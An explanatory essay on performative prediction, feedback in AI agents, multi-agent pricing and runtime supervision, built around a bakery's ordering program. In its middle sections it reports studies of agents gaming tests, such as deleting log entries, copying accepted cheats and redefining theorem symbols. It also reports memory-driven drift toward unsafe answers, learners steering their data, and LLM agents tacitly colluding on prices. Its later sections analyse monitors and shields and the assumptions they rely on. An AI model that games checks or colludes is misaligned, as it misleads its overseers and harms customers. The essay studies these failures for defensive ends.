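Sometimes no single model is stable. Say everyone stays away when the website puts the chance of a crowd above 50%, and everyone comes otherwise. A program that learns only from yesterday will forecast 0%, then 100%, then 0% again, and be wrong every day. If it learns from all past days, its forecasts end up hovering around 50%. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. If a learner's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model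 in hindsight, then choosing at random among the models it has produced is stable, however people respond. The result is broad, but a forecast that hovers around 50% doesn't help anyone decide when to buy bread.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to predict well. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, the loss that θ will have once people respond to it is

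loss of θ on today's data + (loss of θ on its own data − loss of θ on today's data)

A model can reduce the first term by learning about the world as it is, and the term in brackets by steering the world towards something easier to predict. If the shop switches from posting 75% to 83%, the first term rises from 0.1875 to 0.1939, but steering subtracts 0.0106, which more than offsets the increase.

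The optimal model steers by definition, but a real learning program may never learn to steer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when programs do learn this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, the program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The intended solution was to guess zero for both, but if the program guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the present round and raised it by a full point in the next. The designers wanted the agent to consider only the present round.

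Ordinary learning methods almost always behaved as intended until Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, these learners often sacrificed present performance to improve the next round. The goal had not changed, but the selection step kept whichever learners had done well, including those that had made their own task easier.

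Cooperation also arose without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so one cooperative move tended to follow another, and it credited the later move with a reward that the earlier one had produced.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the readership faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed the readership more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below that, perhaps because weak learners couldn't exploit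 the effect.

The researchers tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefited from the changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the two simple tests, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well for the news service. Because these were toy environments with the chance to steer built in, the results can't show how often real systems do it. But they do show that checking what a program is trained to maximize isn't enough to rule out steering. Suppose the owner had twenty shops and each month copied the most accurate ordering program into the four worst. Even if each program were trained only to forecast tomorrow's demand, she would be selecting for any that drove away unpredictable customers.

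### Feedback through memory

An agent's actions can affect its later behaviour even if nobody retrains the model, because the agent can record what it did and read the record later.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It began with 100 worked examples and could look up similar ones for each new question. With this memory fixed, it answered 16.9% of questions correctly. When it stored every answer it gave, accuracy fell to 13.0%, because it copied its earlier mistakes and then stored the copies. When it stored only answers that passed a strict check, accuracy rose to 38.9%. That check compared each answer with the known correct one, which is rarely available in real work. When another language model judged the answers instead, accuracy was 31.4%. The effects were much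 smaller for a second agent, which detected attacks on computer networks.

Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can act on such a rule, keep a record of the action, and infer the rule again from that record after the rule is deleted. In the shop, if the program has a rule that Mondays are quiet, it orders little for Mondays and therefore sells little, and it can derive the same rule from those sales.

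Wang and colleagues compared agents that wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it with agents that kept it. Discarding worked better in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, an agent built on Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained much less from discarding guidance, going from 92.7% to 96.0%. This is good evidence against keeping guidance, but weaker evidence that old errors cause new ones, since they found only associations between the two.

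Memory can also change how an agent treats people. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until it gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with high ratings and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped, a change that a 50-round test would have missed.

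In another of their experiments, a coding agent summarized useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With these summaries in its memory, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4% with an empty memory. Telling it to treat memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies caused the drop or whether any long set of programming notes would have done the same.

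Some agents also rewrite their own procedures. Shao and colleagues let a system improve its way of solving coding problems over 20 rounds. It settled on making three attempts and combining them, which looked harmless. But refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

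*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code. When the researchers asked it to stop inventing the results of tools it hadn't used, one version scored very well without solving the problem, by removing the log entries that the test relied on. The shop's program could similarly get a perfect forecasting record by editing the stock file to match its forecasts.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether undoing an agent's edits to its own instructions restores its old behaviour. Researchers let an agent edit its instructions and build up memories while using the new version. They then restore the old instructions, measure how far the agent's answers still differ from the original ones, and divide this by the difference before the restoration. A ratio of 0 means that undoing the edit restored the old behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means that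 it brought the answers no closer to the originals.

### What old records can show

Data collected under one policy may mislead anyone who wants to try another. Krueger and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would take away the treatment that had kept them safe.

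In the shop, the records also become less informative as the program improves. While the forecasts rose from 40 to 70 to 85, the owner could work out how customers responded to a fuller shelf. Once the program has settled at 100, every day looks the same, and the records fit a constant demand of 100 as well as they fit a demand of 50 plus half the stock. These two explanations imply different demand if she stocked 140, but another year of identical days wouldn't show which is right. She could find out by stocking 80 on a few randomly chosen days and seeing whether demand falls to 90. She would lose some sales, and she would need enough of these days to tell the effect from ordinary variation.

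Even then, she would learn only how customers respond to different amounts of stock. She might also want to know what demand would be if she stopped using forecasts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) treats this as a separate question and points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not cover it, because the framework always assumes that some model is in use.

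### Useful feedback

Control depends on feedback, so these problems don't mean that designers should try to eliminate it. A thermostat and the shop's nightly subtraction both compare a measurement with a target that the system doesn't choose, and push the measurement back towards it. The refund habit had no such target. The agent's own refunds produced the high ratings that it took as evidence for giving more refunds.

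Some predictions are useful because they change the outcome. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers of a collision, which works best when drivers then avoid the collision. Farina and Perdomo describe schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, students below the cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those above it. A school that judged the predictions only by their accuracy would think they were failing, and might retrain the model until it no longer identified the students who needed help.

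## What do other agents add?

Customers may respond to a shop's forecast, but most aren't trying to work out how the shop made it. A rival may be. If the rival also runs an ordering program, the best order for each program depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other predicts.

Suppose that each Saturday, each of the two shops discounts either rolls or cakes without knowing which the other has chosen. The rival has the better spot, so if both discount the same thing, he takes £10 of trade from the first shop. If they discount different things, the first shop takes £10 from him. Game theorists call this matching pennies.

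If the program expects the rival to discount rolls, it should discount cakes. If he expects that, he should discount cakes too, so the program should switch to rolls, and so on without end. More computing power doesn't help, because the rival can always reason one step further.

The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Here the only equilibrium is for both shops to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Each shop can then correctly predict the other's probabilities but not its actual choice, and neither can profit from the prediction.

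Many games have several equilibria. Suppose each shop closes one day a week, on Monday or Tuesday, and both lose regulars to the supermarket if they close on the same day. One equilibrium is for the program's shop to close on Monday and the rival's on Tuesday, and another is the reverse. Somebody who knew both shops' accounts perfectly still couldn't tell which would happen. The concept of equilibrium also assumes that players predict each other correctly, without explaining how they come to do so.

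### Foster and Young's theorem

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that rational players in some very simple games can't learn to predict each other by watching each other play.

In their theorem, two players repeat a game forever and see all of each other's actions. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both to randomize. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range before play starts. Each player knows the range and their own payoffs, but not the other player's payoffs. Both are perfectly rational, meaning they always choose the best action given their forecasts, and they may care about later rounds as well as the present one. They can start with any beliefs and use any learning rule based on observed actions.

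According to the theorem, if the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, and play fails to come close to equilibrium. A player has learned to predict if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the other player's actual ones shrinks to zero, so a few bad forecasts don't matter.

The argument is easiest to follow if both shops care only about the coming Saturday. Say that having the only cheap rolls in the street is worth £11 to the program's owner instead of £10. If the program puts the chance that the rival discounts rolls at 50%, its two options are worth

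rolls: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 11 = 0.50

cakes: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

A rational program will therefore be certain to discount rolls. If the rival predicts well, he will expect this and be certain to discount rolls too, so the forecast of 50% was badly wrong. For both shops to predict each other correctly, at least one has to choose at random, because if both choices were certain, one shop would always want to change its own.

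But a rational shop chooses at random only if its two options are worth exactly the same. For this program, that requires a forecast of exactly 21/41. After ten Saturdays there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so its learning rule can produce at most about a million different forecasts. The £11 could have been any amount in a continuous range, so the probability that any of those forecasts makes the two options exactly equal is zero. So every Saturday at least one shop forecasts badly.

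Players who look further ahead are harder to analyze, because they can use threats and rewards that involve no randomness. Foster and Young show that if such players predicted each other well, both would have to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero. The conclusion is a little weaker for these players, in that at least one player's forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive share of rounds, but not necessarily in all of them.

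An outside observer may still predict average behavior well. Foster and Young point out that if each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far, average play in matching pennies converges to the equilibrium. Someone with several years of records could then estimate quite accurately how often the rival discounts rolls, even while the two shops keep misjudging each other's next move.

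The theorem also assumes that players will act on an advantage of a fraction of a penny. If each shop tossed a coin whenever its options differed in value by £1 or less, both could correctly forecast 50%.

### Agents that can model one another

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1993. They proved that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives a nonzero probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

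If each shop believes that the other discounts rolls with some fixed but unknown probability, each will work out its best response every week and choose it without randomizing. That choice changes as the records grow, so neither shop discounts with a fixed probability, and both beliefs are false. Adding the missing strategy to the list of possibilities doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Once a shop adds its rival's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its own best strategy. The rival then has to add that new strategy to its own list, which changes the rival's best strategy again.

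In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed a list of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could follow, along with the best responses to beliefs about which strategies on the list other agents follow. They used a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, from *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with more than a certain probability, even if the other program also uses the oracle.

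A program could query the oracle about which output the program itself is more likely to give, and then give the other one. The oracle avoids a paradox by answering this query at random. The program then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so neither answer is wrong.

Agents that start from this list come close to equilibrium in the long run if they know which game they are playing, but they may not otherwise. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each is almost certain that it will lose everything forever if it departs from its pattern, so neither changes, even though the second agent loses two rounds in three.

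Agents can escape this trap with Thompson sampling, where they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act on it for a while. The randomness makes them explore enough to approach equilibrium, even in a game they didn't know in advance. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the original two-action oracle to more actions.

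These results don't contradict Foster and Young, whose players don't know each other's payoffs and always take the exact best action. The agents that start out knowing the game don't meet the first condition, and those that use Thompson sampling don't meet the second. Neither kind of agent can run in a shop, because a computer can only approximate the oracle, and nobody can tell at any stage how close its answers are.

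Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so what an agent does can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Most theories instead assume that an agent's choice is separate from the world it is predicting.

Suppose the rival buys a copy of the same program, and each copy decides whether to cut its prices. If both hold their prices, each shop earns £100. If both cut, each earns £60. If only one cuts, it earns £130 and the other £30. Whatever the other shop does, cutting earns £30 more, so on the standard theory both cut and earn £60. Now let q be the probability a program gives to the other copy's making the same choice as itself. It then expects

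hold: 100q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 70q

cut: 60q + 130(1 − q) = 130 − 70q

and holding is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. For identical copies q is close to 1, so both hold.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and one shop's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory tells the agent to pick the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents reason evidentially, argue that this is right for agents with common code or training, which do tend to behave alike. That similarity is a good reason for an agent to use its own behaviour to forecast the other's, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should rely on the similarity when choosing what to do. A program that overestimates the similarity will also end up with £30. If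 its estimate is right, the shops cooperate at their customers' expense.

### Two booksellers

Two programs that follow simple rules can interact badly even when neither tries to predict the other. In April 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about fruit flies. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

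Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes watching the two sellers' prices for the next week or so. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If pₙ is bordeebook's price after n rounds, then

pₙ₊₁ = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × pₙ ≈ 1.268 pₙ

The price rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97.

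Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath probably had the book and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have it and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. If the sellers had tested their rules against a fixed price of $100, profnath would have got $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and neither would have seen anything wrong. The prices spiralled upward because the two multipliers had a product greater than 1, and each seller's code contained only one of them. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have fallen slowly towards zero.

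Anyone who knew both rules could predict the next price almost to the cent, so this failure is very different from the one in Foster and Young's theorem. The sellers lacked information that they could have worked out from a few days of public prices. But before either rule went live, they could not have learned it by checking one program, however thoroughly.

### Language-model agents that set prices

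Economists already knew that simple learning programs could keep prices high without any agreement, but only after long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would do the same straight away.

In a simulated market, two firms sold similar products. In each of 300 periods, a separate agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's price. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own firm's sales and profits, and could leave plans for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, without any suggestion that they collude or any hint that the competitor was a program.

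For a product that costs £1 to make, the one-period equilibrium price in this market is about £1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about £1.92. In 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, the agents' prices ended up above the equilibrium level. How far above depended on a small difference in wording that few owners would expect to matter. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and agents given it earned close to a monopolist's profits. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and led to lower prices.

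Fish and colleagues also found that concern about price wars was one reason for the high prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more than it had the first time. The concern was reasonable, because agents on average responded to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices, though these cuts faded over several periods.

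Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the plans affected the prices. The experiment shows that two agents can keep prices high without exchanging any messages for a regulator to find. The results held when demand was noisy, when the firms used different pricing agents, and with the newer GPT-5.2. But the experiment doesn't measure how often real shops' agents will keep prices high, since real sellers face new competitors and have owners who can overrule a price. Real cases may also be hard to recognize, because outsiders rarely know a seller's costs or what a competitive price would be.

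Agents may soon do the buying as well. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, at the customers' expense. It also describes simulated firms, run by language models with persistent memory, that divided a market among themselves without exchanging messages. In the bread trade, one shop might gradually stop selling cakes while the other stops selling rolls. These studies show that such behaviour is possible, but how much customers would lose depends on the shopping agents they actually use, and developers can correct a bias once they know of it.

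### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work together can pick up habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

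Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An owner who tested the model only on its own would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a team.

Vaid then changed one detail at a time. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Agents evidently treated the acceptance label as permission, but even a rejected cheat showed them a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled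 cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Without warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

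Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, so the comparisons show that seeing one caused more cheating on these tasks. They are weaker evidence about how often cheating would start in a real team, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem had a faulty test.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an exploit that nobody planted. The agents were proving mathematical conjectures, and one found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the statement trivially true. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

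*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. Cases like this show that agents can spread exploits without an experimenter's help, but they make it harder to measure how much agents influence one another. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of them might have cheated without it.

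### When interaction makes prediction easier

Being predictable hurts a shop in the Saturday discount game but helps both shops in the game about closing days. Once the rival has closed on Tuesdays for a few weeks, the program's shop does best to close on Mondays, which gives the rival a reason to keep closing on Tuesdays. A convention like this, or like driving on the left, lets each side predict the other from habit, without any theory of what the other is thinking.

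A commitment can do this more quickly. If the rival signs a year's lease that requires him to close on Tuesdays, the program can plan around it from the first week. A shop that knows the baker's rule about small orders likewise doesn't have to guess how he will react to an order for five loaves. In the discount game, by contrast, a shop that publicly committed to cheap rolls would only be telling the rival what to match.

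Market rules can make it unnecessary to predict other agents, which avoids the regress of agents predicting each other's predictions. Suppose the baker auctions his last 20 loaves, and they are worth £30 to the shop. If the highest bidder pays his own bid, the program should bid just above the next highest bid, so it has to guess what the others will do. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the program's best bid is £30, whatever the others bid. A lower bid might lose loaves it could have had for £25, and a higher one might win them for £35.

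A price limit would have helped the booksellers. If bordeebook's program had never charged more than $200, the two prices would have settled within days at $200 and $199.66, still far above the $35.54 that other sellers were charging for the book.

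## How can a running agent be kept within limits?

A price cap would have stopped the booksellers' spiral even if nobody had predicted it, because it checks each new price before customers see it. Ordinary software rarely needs to be checked while it runs. A company can test a compiler, approve it and use it for years, since it will keep handling the same source code the same way. Approving the shop's program in January is a much weaker guide to how it will behave in June. By then it will have five months of its own notes, and the shop may have a new baker and a rival who has learned the program's habits. The owner has to keep checking the program while it runs, but she can't check everything it does.

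### What a supervisor can prevent

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), set out a theory of supervision for factories, computer networks and other systems that change through separate events, such as a machine breaking down. Some events are controllable, meaning that a supervisor can prevent them, and the rest are uncontrollable. In the shop, a supervisor can block an order but can't stop the baker's van from being late. The supervisor uses what has happened so far to decide which controllable events to allow next, but it can't make any event happen.

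Let L be the set of all event sequences that could really happen, and K the set of sequences the owner accepts. Write K̄ for all the beginnings of sequences in K, and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce exactly K only if K is controllable:

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

In words, if everything has been acceptable so far and something happens that the supervisor can't prevent, the result must still be acceptable. The rule that bread must always arrive before opening time fails this test. Placing an order is acceptable, but the delivery may then be late, and the supervisor can't prevent that.

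Some rules fail the test but have a stricter version that passes. Suppose the shop has room for 80 loaves. There are 30 on the shelf and 40 on the way, and the program is about to order another 20. If both deliveries arrive before any customers do, the shop will have 90. To prevent this, the supervisor has to work back from the overflow to the last event it can block. It can't block either delivery, so it must block the order for 20 loaves, even though the shop is less than half full at the time.

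Ramadge and Wonham prove that every rule has a largest controllable part, which may be empty. For a system with finitely many states, working backwards in this way finds this part, and the resulting supervisor blocks no more than it has to. The computation needed grows moderately with the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components.

Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with one door that nobody can close. The supervisor must keep the animals out of the same room and make sure that each can always return to its own room. As soon as either animal leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the other in. Without the requirement that the animals can return, a supervisor could satisfy almost any rule by blocking everything. For example, it could prevent late bread deliveries by never letting the shop order bread.

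This all assumes that the supervisor sees every event. For a supervisor that doesn't, *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) adds the condition that the rule must also be observable. Roughly, this means the supervisor must never need to make different decisions after two histories that look the same to it. If the baker sometimes leaves bread at the back door without telling anyone, the supervisor can't know whether another 20 loaves will fit.

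### What stopping a program can't achieve

The simplest supervisor is a monitor that watches a program and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which forbid something bad, and not liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. The monitor decides from what has happened so far, so it can reject a run only if some finite part of it is already unacceptable. In one of his examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can simply do nothing.

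A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties, such as the owner's two-night deadline for reordering when the shelf is low. Stopping the program on the second night doesn't place the order. Schneider explains that a monitor can't enforce such deadlines because it can't stop time from passing. It can enforce a limit measured in the program's own steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps.

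Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), combine this result with the distinction between events that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe. In their examples, a monitor can enforce a rule that bans logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block them, but it can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of a request. Similarly, a monitor could ban new orders for three days after the baker fails to deliver, but it couldn't guarantee bread within three hours of an order.

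The owner can partly solve this by letting the monitor act. If the program hasn't ordered by nine o'clock on the second night, the monitor could order 40 loaves itself. This meets the ordering deadline as long as the baker's page is working, but it doesn't prevent late vans. The monitor also now contains a small ordering program, which somebody has to check too.

### Checking every action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) applies this kind of supervision to learning agents. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to do something dangerous to find out that it is dangerous. A shield prevents this by giving the agent a list of safe actions, or by replacing an unsafe action the agent has chosen. Software builds the shield from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield works however the agent learns. In the experiments,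 agents with shields did at least as well as those without, and usually learned better. The main drawback is that somebody must already know roughly which actions are unsafe. A shield could stop the ordering program from asking for fewer than 20 loaves, but only if the owner had heard about the baker's rule.

Developers now put similar checks around language models. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent that makes formally verified plans, with a monitor that checks each action against written rules before it happens. On a simulated airline's customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 60.0% of the time with up to eight planning retries. With only three retries, it averaged 50.8% on a score that counts a task as a success only if the agent also followed the rules, and it broke no rules in any of five runs. This result was clearly better than having no guardrail, but not clearly better than AgentSpec,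 an earlier system of the same kind. The checks took very little time compared with running the language model. Even when it broke no rules, the agent still failed a large share of the tasks.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks before each action can raise an agent's success rate as well as its safety. Some forbidden actions quietly change a record in a way that makes the task impossible to finish, so blocking them gives the agent another chance. For example, if the shop's program tried to close its account with the baker to save a monthly fee, blocking that action would leave it able to order tomorrow's bread.

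The choice of checker also matters because many rules concern the sequence of events, such as a rule that the agent must check the price before it places an order. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an automatic logic solver to compare an agent's whole sequence of actions with such rules. A second language model could read the rules in plain English, but *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that language models got worse at judging such rules when the relevant events were further apart or when there were more rules to track. An ordinary program avoids these mistakes if the events are labelled correctly. A sensible division is to use a language model, if at all, to decide whether a message counts as an order, and ordinary code to decide whether an order is allowed at that point.

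*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies Ramadge and Wonham's theory directly to language-model agents. An agent's proposed actions are controllable, while the results of those actions, human decisions and outside incidents are not. Approvals and budgets are tokens that an action uses up. If the owner approves one order of 200 loaves for a festival, the program can place that order only once. A second attempt fails, even if a deceptive email has led the language model to treat it as approved. A simple note marked "approved" would not prevent a second order, because the program could read the note again next week.

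In this design, every request costs money, and a language model that is refused may just ask again. Gu and Zhu show that the least restrictive supervisor can therefore hinder the agent more than a stricter one. In their example, an agent must run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it releases new software. Suppose it tends to ask for permission to release as soon as the tests are done, before the scan. The supervisor can prevent many pointless requests by making it do the scan first. With their illustrative costs, this is worthwhile if the chance of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%.

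Gu and Zhu prove that the agent can't reach a forbidden state, but the proof relies on four assumptions about the match between the supervisor's records and the real system. First, the records must be right at the start, so they can't include an approval that nobody gave. Second, they must stay right, which they won't if the software classifies a command to delete the live database as one to delete a test copy. Third, the list of forbidden states must be complete. Fourth, no action by the agent may bypass the supervisor, and no incident may go unreported to it. Gu and Zhu also leave the contents of a permitted action to a separate check that they don't analyze, so their supervisor would count orders correctly even if the program sent them all to a fraudulent bakery.

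### Acting before the limit

Operating systems usually enforce limits on memory or computing time by stopping a program that exceeds them. Foster, who defines agents by their ability to generate policies, argues that stopping an agent at that point is often too late, because it may already have spent the money or done something it can't undo. In addition to limits, he wants agents to have budgets that they take into account when they plan, and he wants the surrounding system to predict overspending and step in early.

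Suppose the owner allows £1,200 for bread in a 30-day month, and loaves cost £1 each. If the program treats the £1,200 only as a limit and orders 50 loaves a day, the money runs out after 24 days and the shop has no bread for the last six. If the program treats it as a budget, it can work out after ten days at that rate that it has £700 left for 20 days, and cut its orders to 35 a day. Foster calls this graceful degradation. The owner should still enforce the limit outside the program, in case the program miscalculates or makes a bad decision.

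Overspending is hardest to predict when bills arrive late. If the baker charges at the end of the month, the bank balance doesn't reflect the program's orders until then. The supervisor therefore has to count money as spent as soon as the program commits it, just as it had to count loaves that were still on the way.

Irreversible actions need even earlier attention. Foster recommends that agents prefer reversible actions and require a stronger justification for the others. Gu and Zhu found a case in which the supervisor needs a chance to stop an action after it has started, which depends on how the outside system works. After their agent starts to release new software, an incident may lead the company to freeze all releases. If the release can't be interrupted, it may go live during the freeze, and a supervisor can prevent this only by never allowing a release. The solution is to release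 in two phases, so that the supervisor can still refuse the second. The shop's owner could likewise ask the baker to accept cancellations until he starts baking at four in the morning. Then, if a pipe bursts at midnight and floods the shop, the supervisor can cancel an order that was reasonable at six in the evening.

### People as supervisors

A person can notice a strange order that breaks no written rule, but she can't check everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how people supervise agents. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that figure had risen to over 45 minutes, though it then fell a little.

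People gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

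This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruptions are also not always a sign of careful oversight. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing information or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many serious mistakes people caught or missed.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. People were less involved in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest tasks (87%), probably in part because complex work has too many steps to approve one by one. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible.

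That last figure suggests a practical rule that agents must ask only before irreversible actions. A typical agent in this sample would then ask about once every 125 actions, which a person could reasonably handle. Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, but a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps a day is likely to stop reading them. Foster also treats human attention as scarce, and thinks agents need clear rules for when to ask. The shop's owner could allow any order between 20 and 60 loaves and have the program message her about the rest.

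The data cover only one company's models, mostly doing software work, in late 2025 and early 2026. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes mistakenly labeled them as involving a person. Some of the most dangerous-looking actions were probably tests. For persistent agents, the biggest gap is that Anthropic couldn't connect the actions of other companies' agents into longer runs. Viewed one at a time, twenty-five orders of 40 loaves each look harmless, even if sending them all on the same evening would be a disaster.

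### Tools instead of agents

People could try to do without a persistent agent instead of supervising one. The shop's owner might wipe the program's memory every night, give it only short tasks, or have it suggest an order for her to place.

Wiping an agent's memory prevents some of the problems that build up over a long run. The simulated customer-service agent, for instance, learned to give away refunds by storing records of refunds and high ratings. But Foster points out that stopping an agent can also destroy useful knowledge and half-finished plans. Andon Labs thought that its café agent ordered too much bread because it had forgotten its earlier orders. A reset also clears only the program's memory and doesn't cancel orders the agent has already placed.

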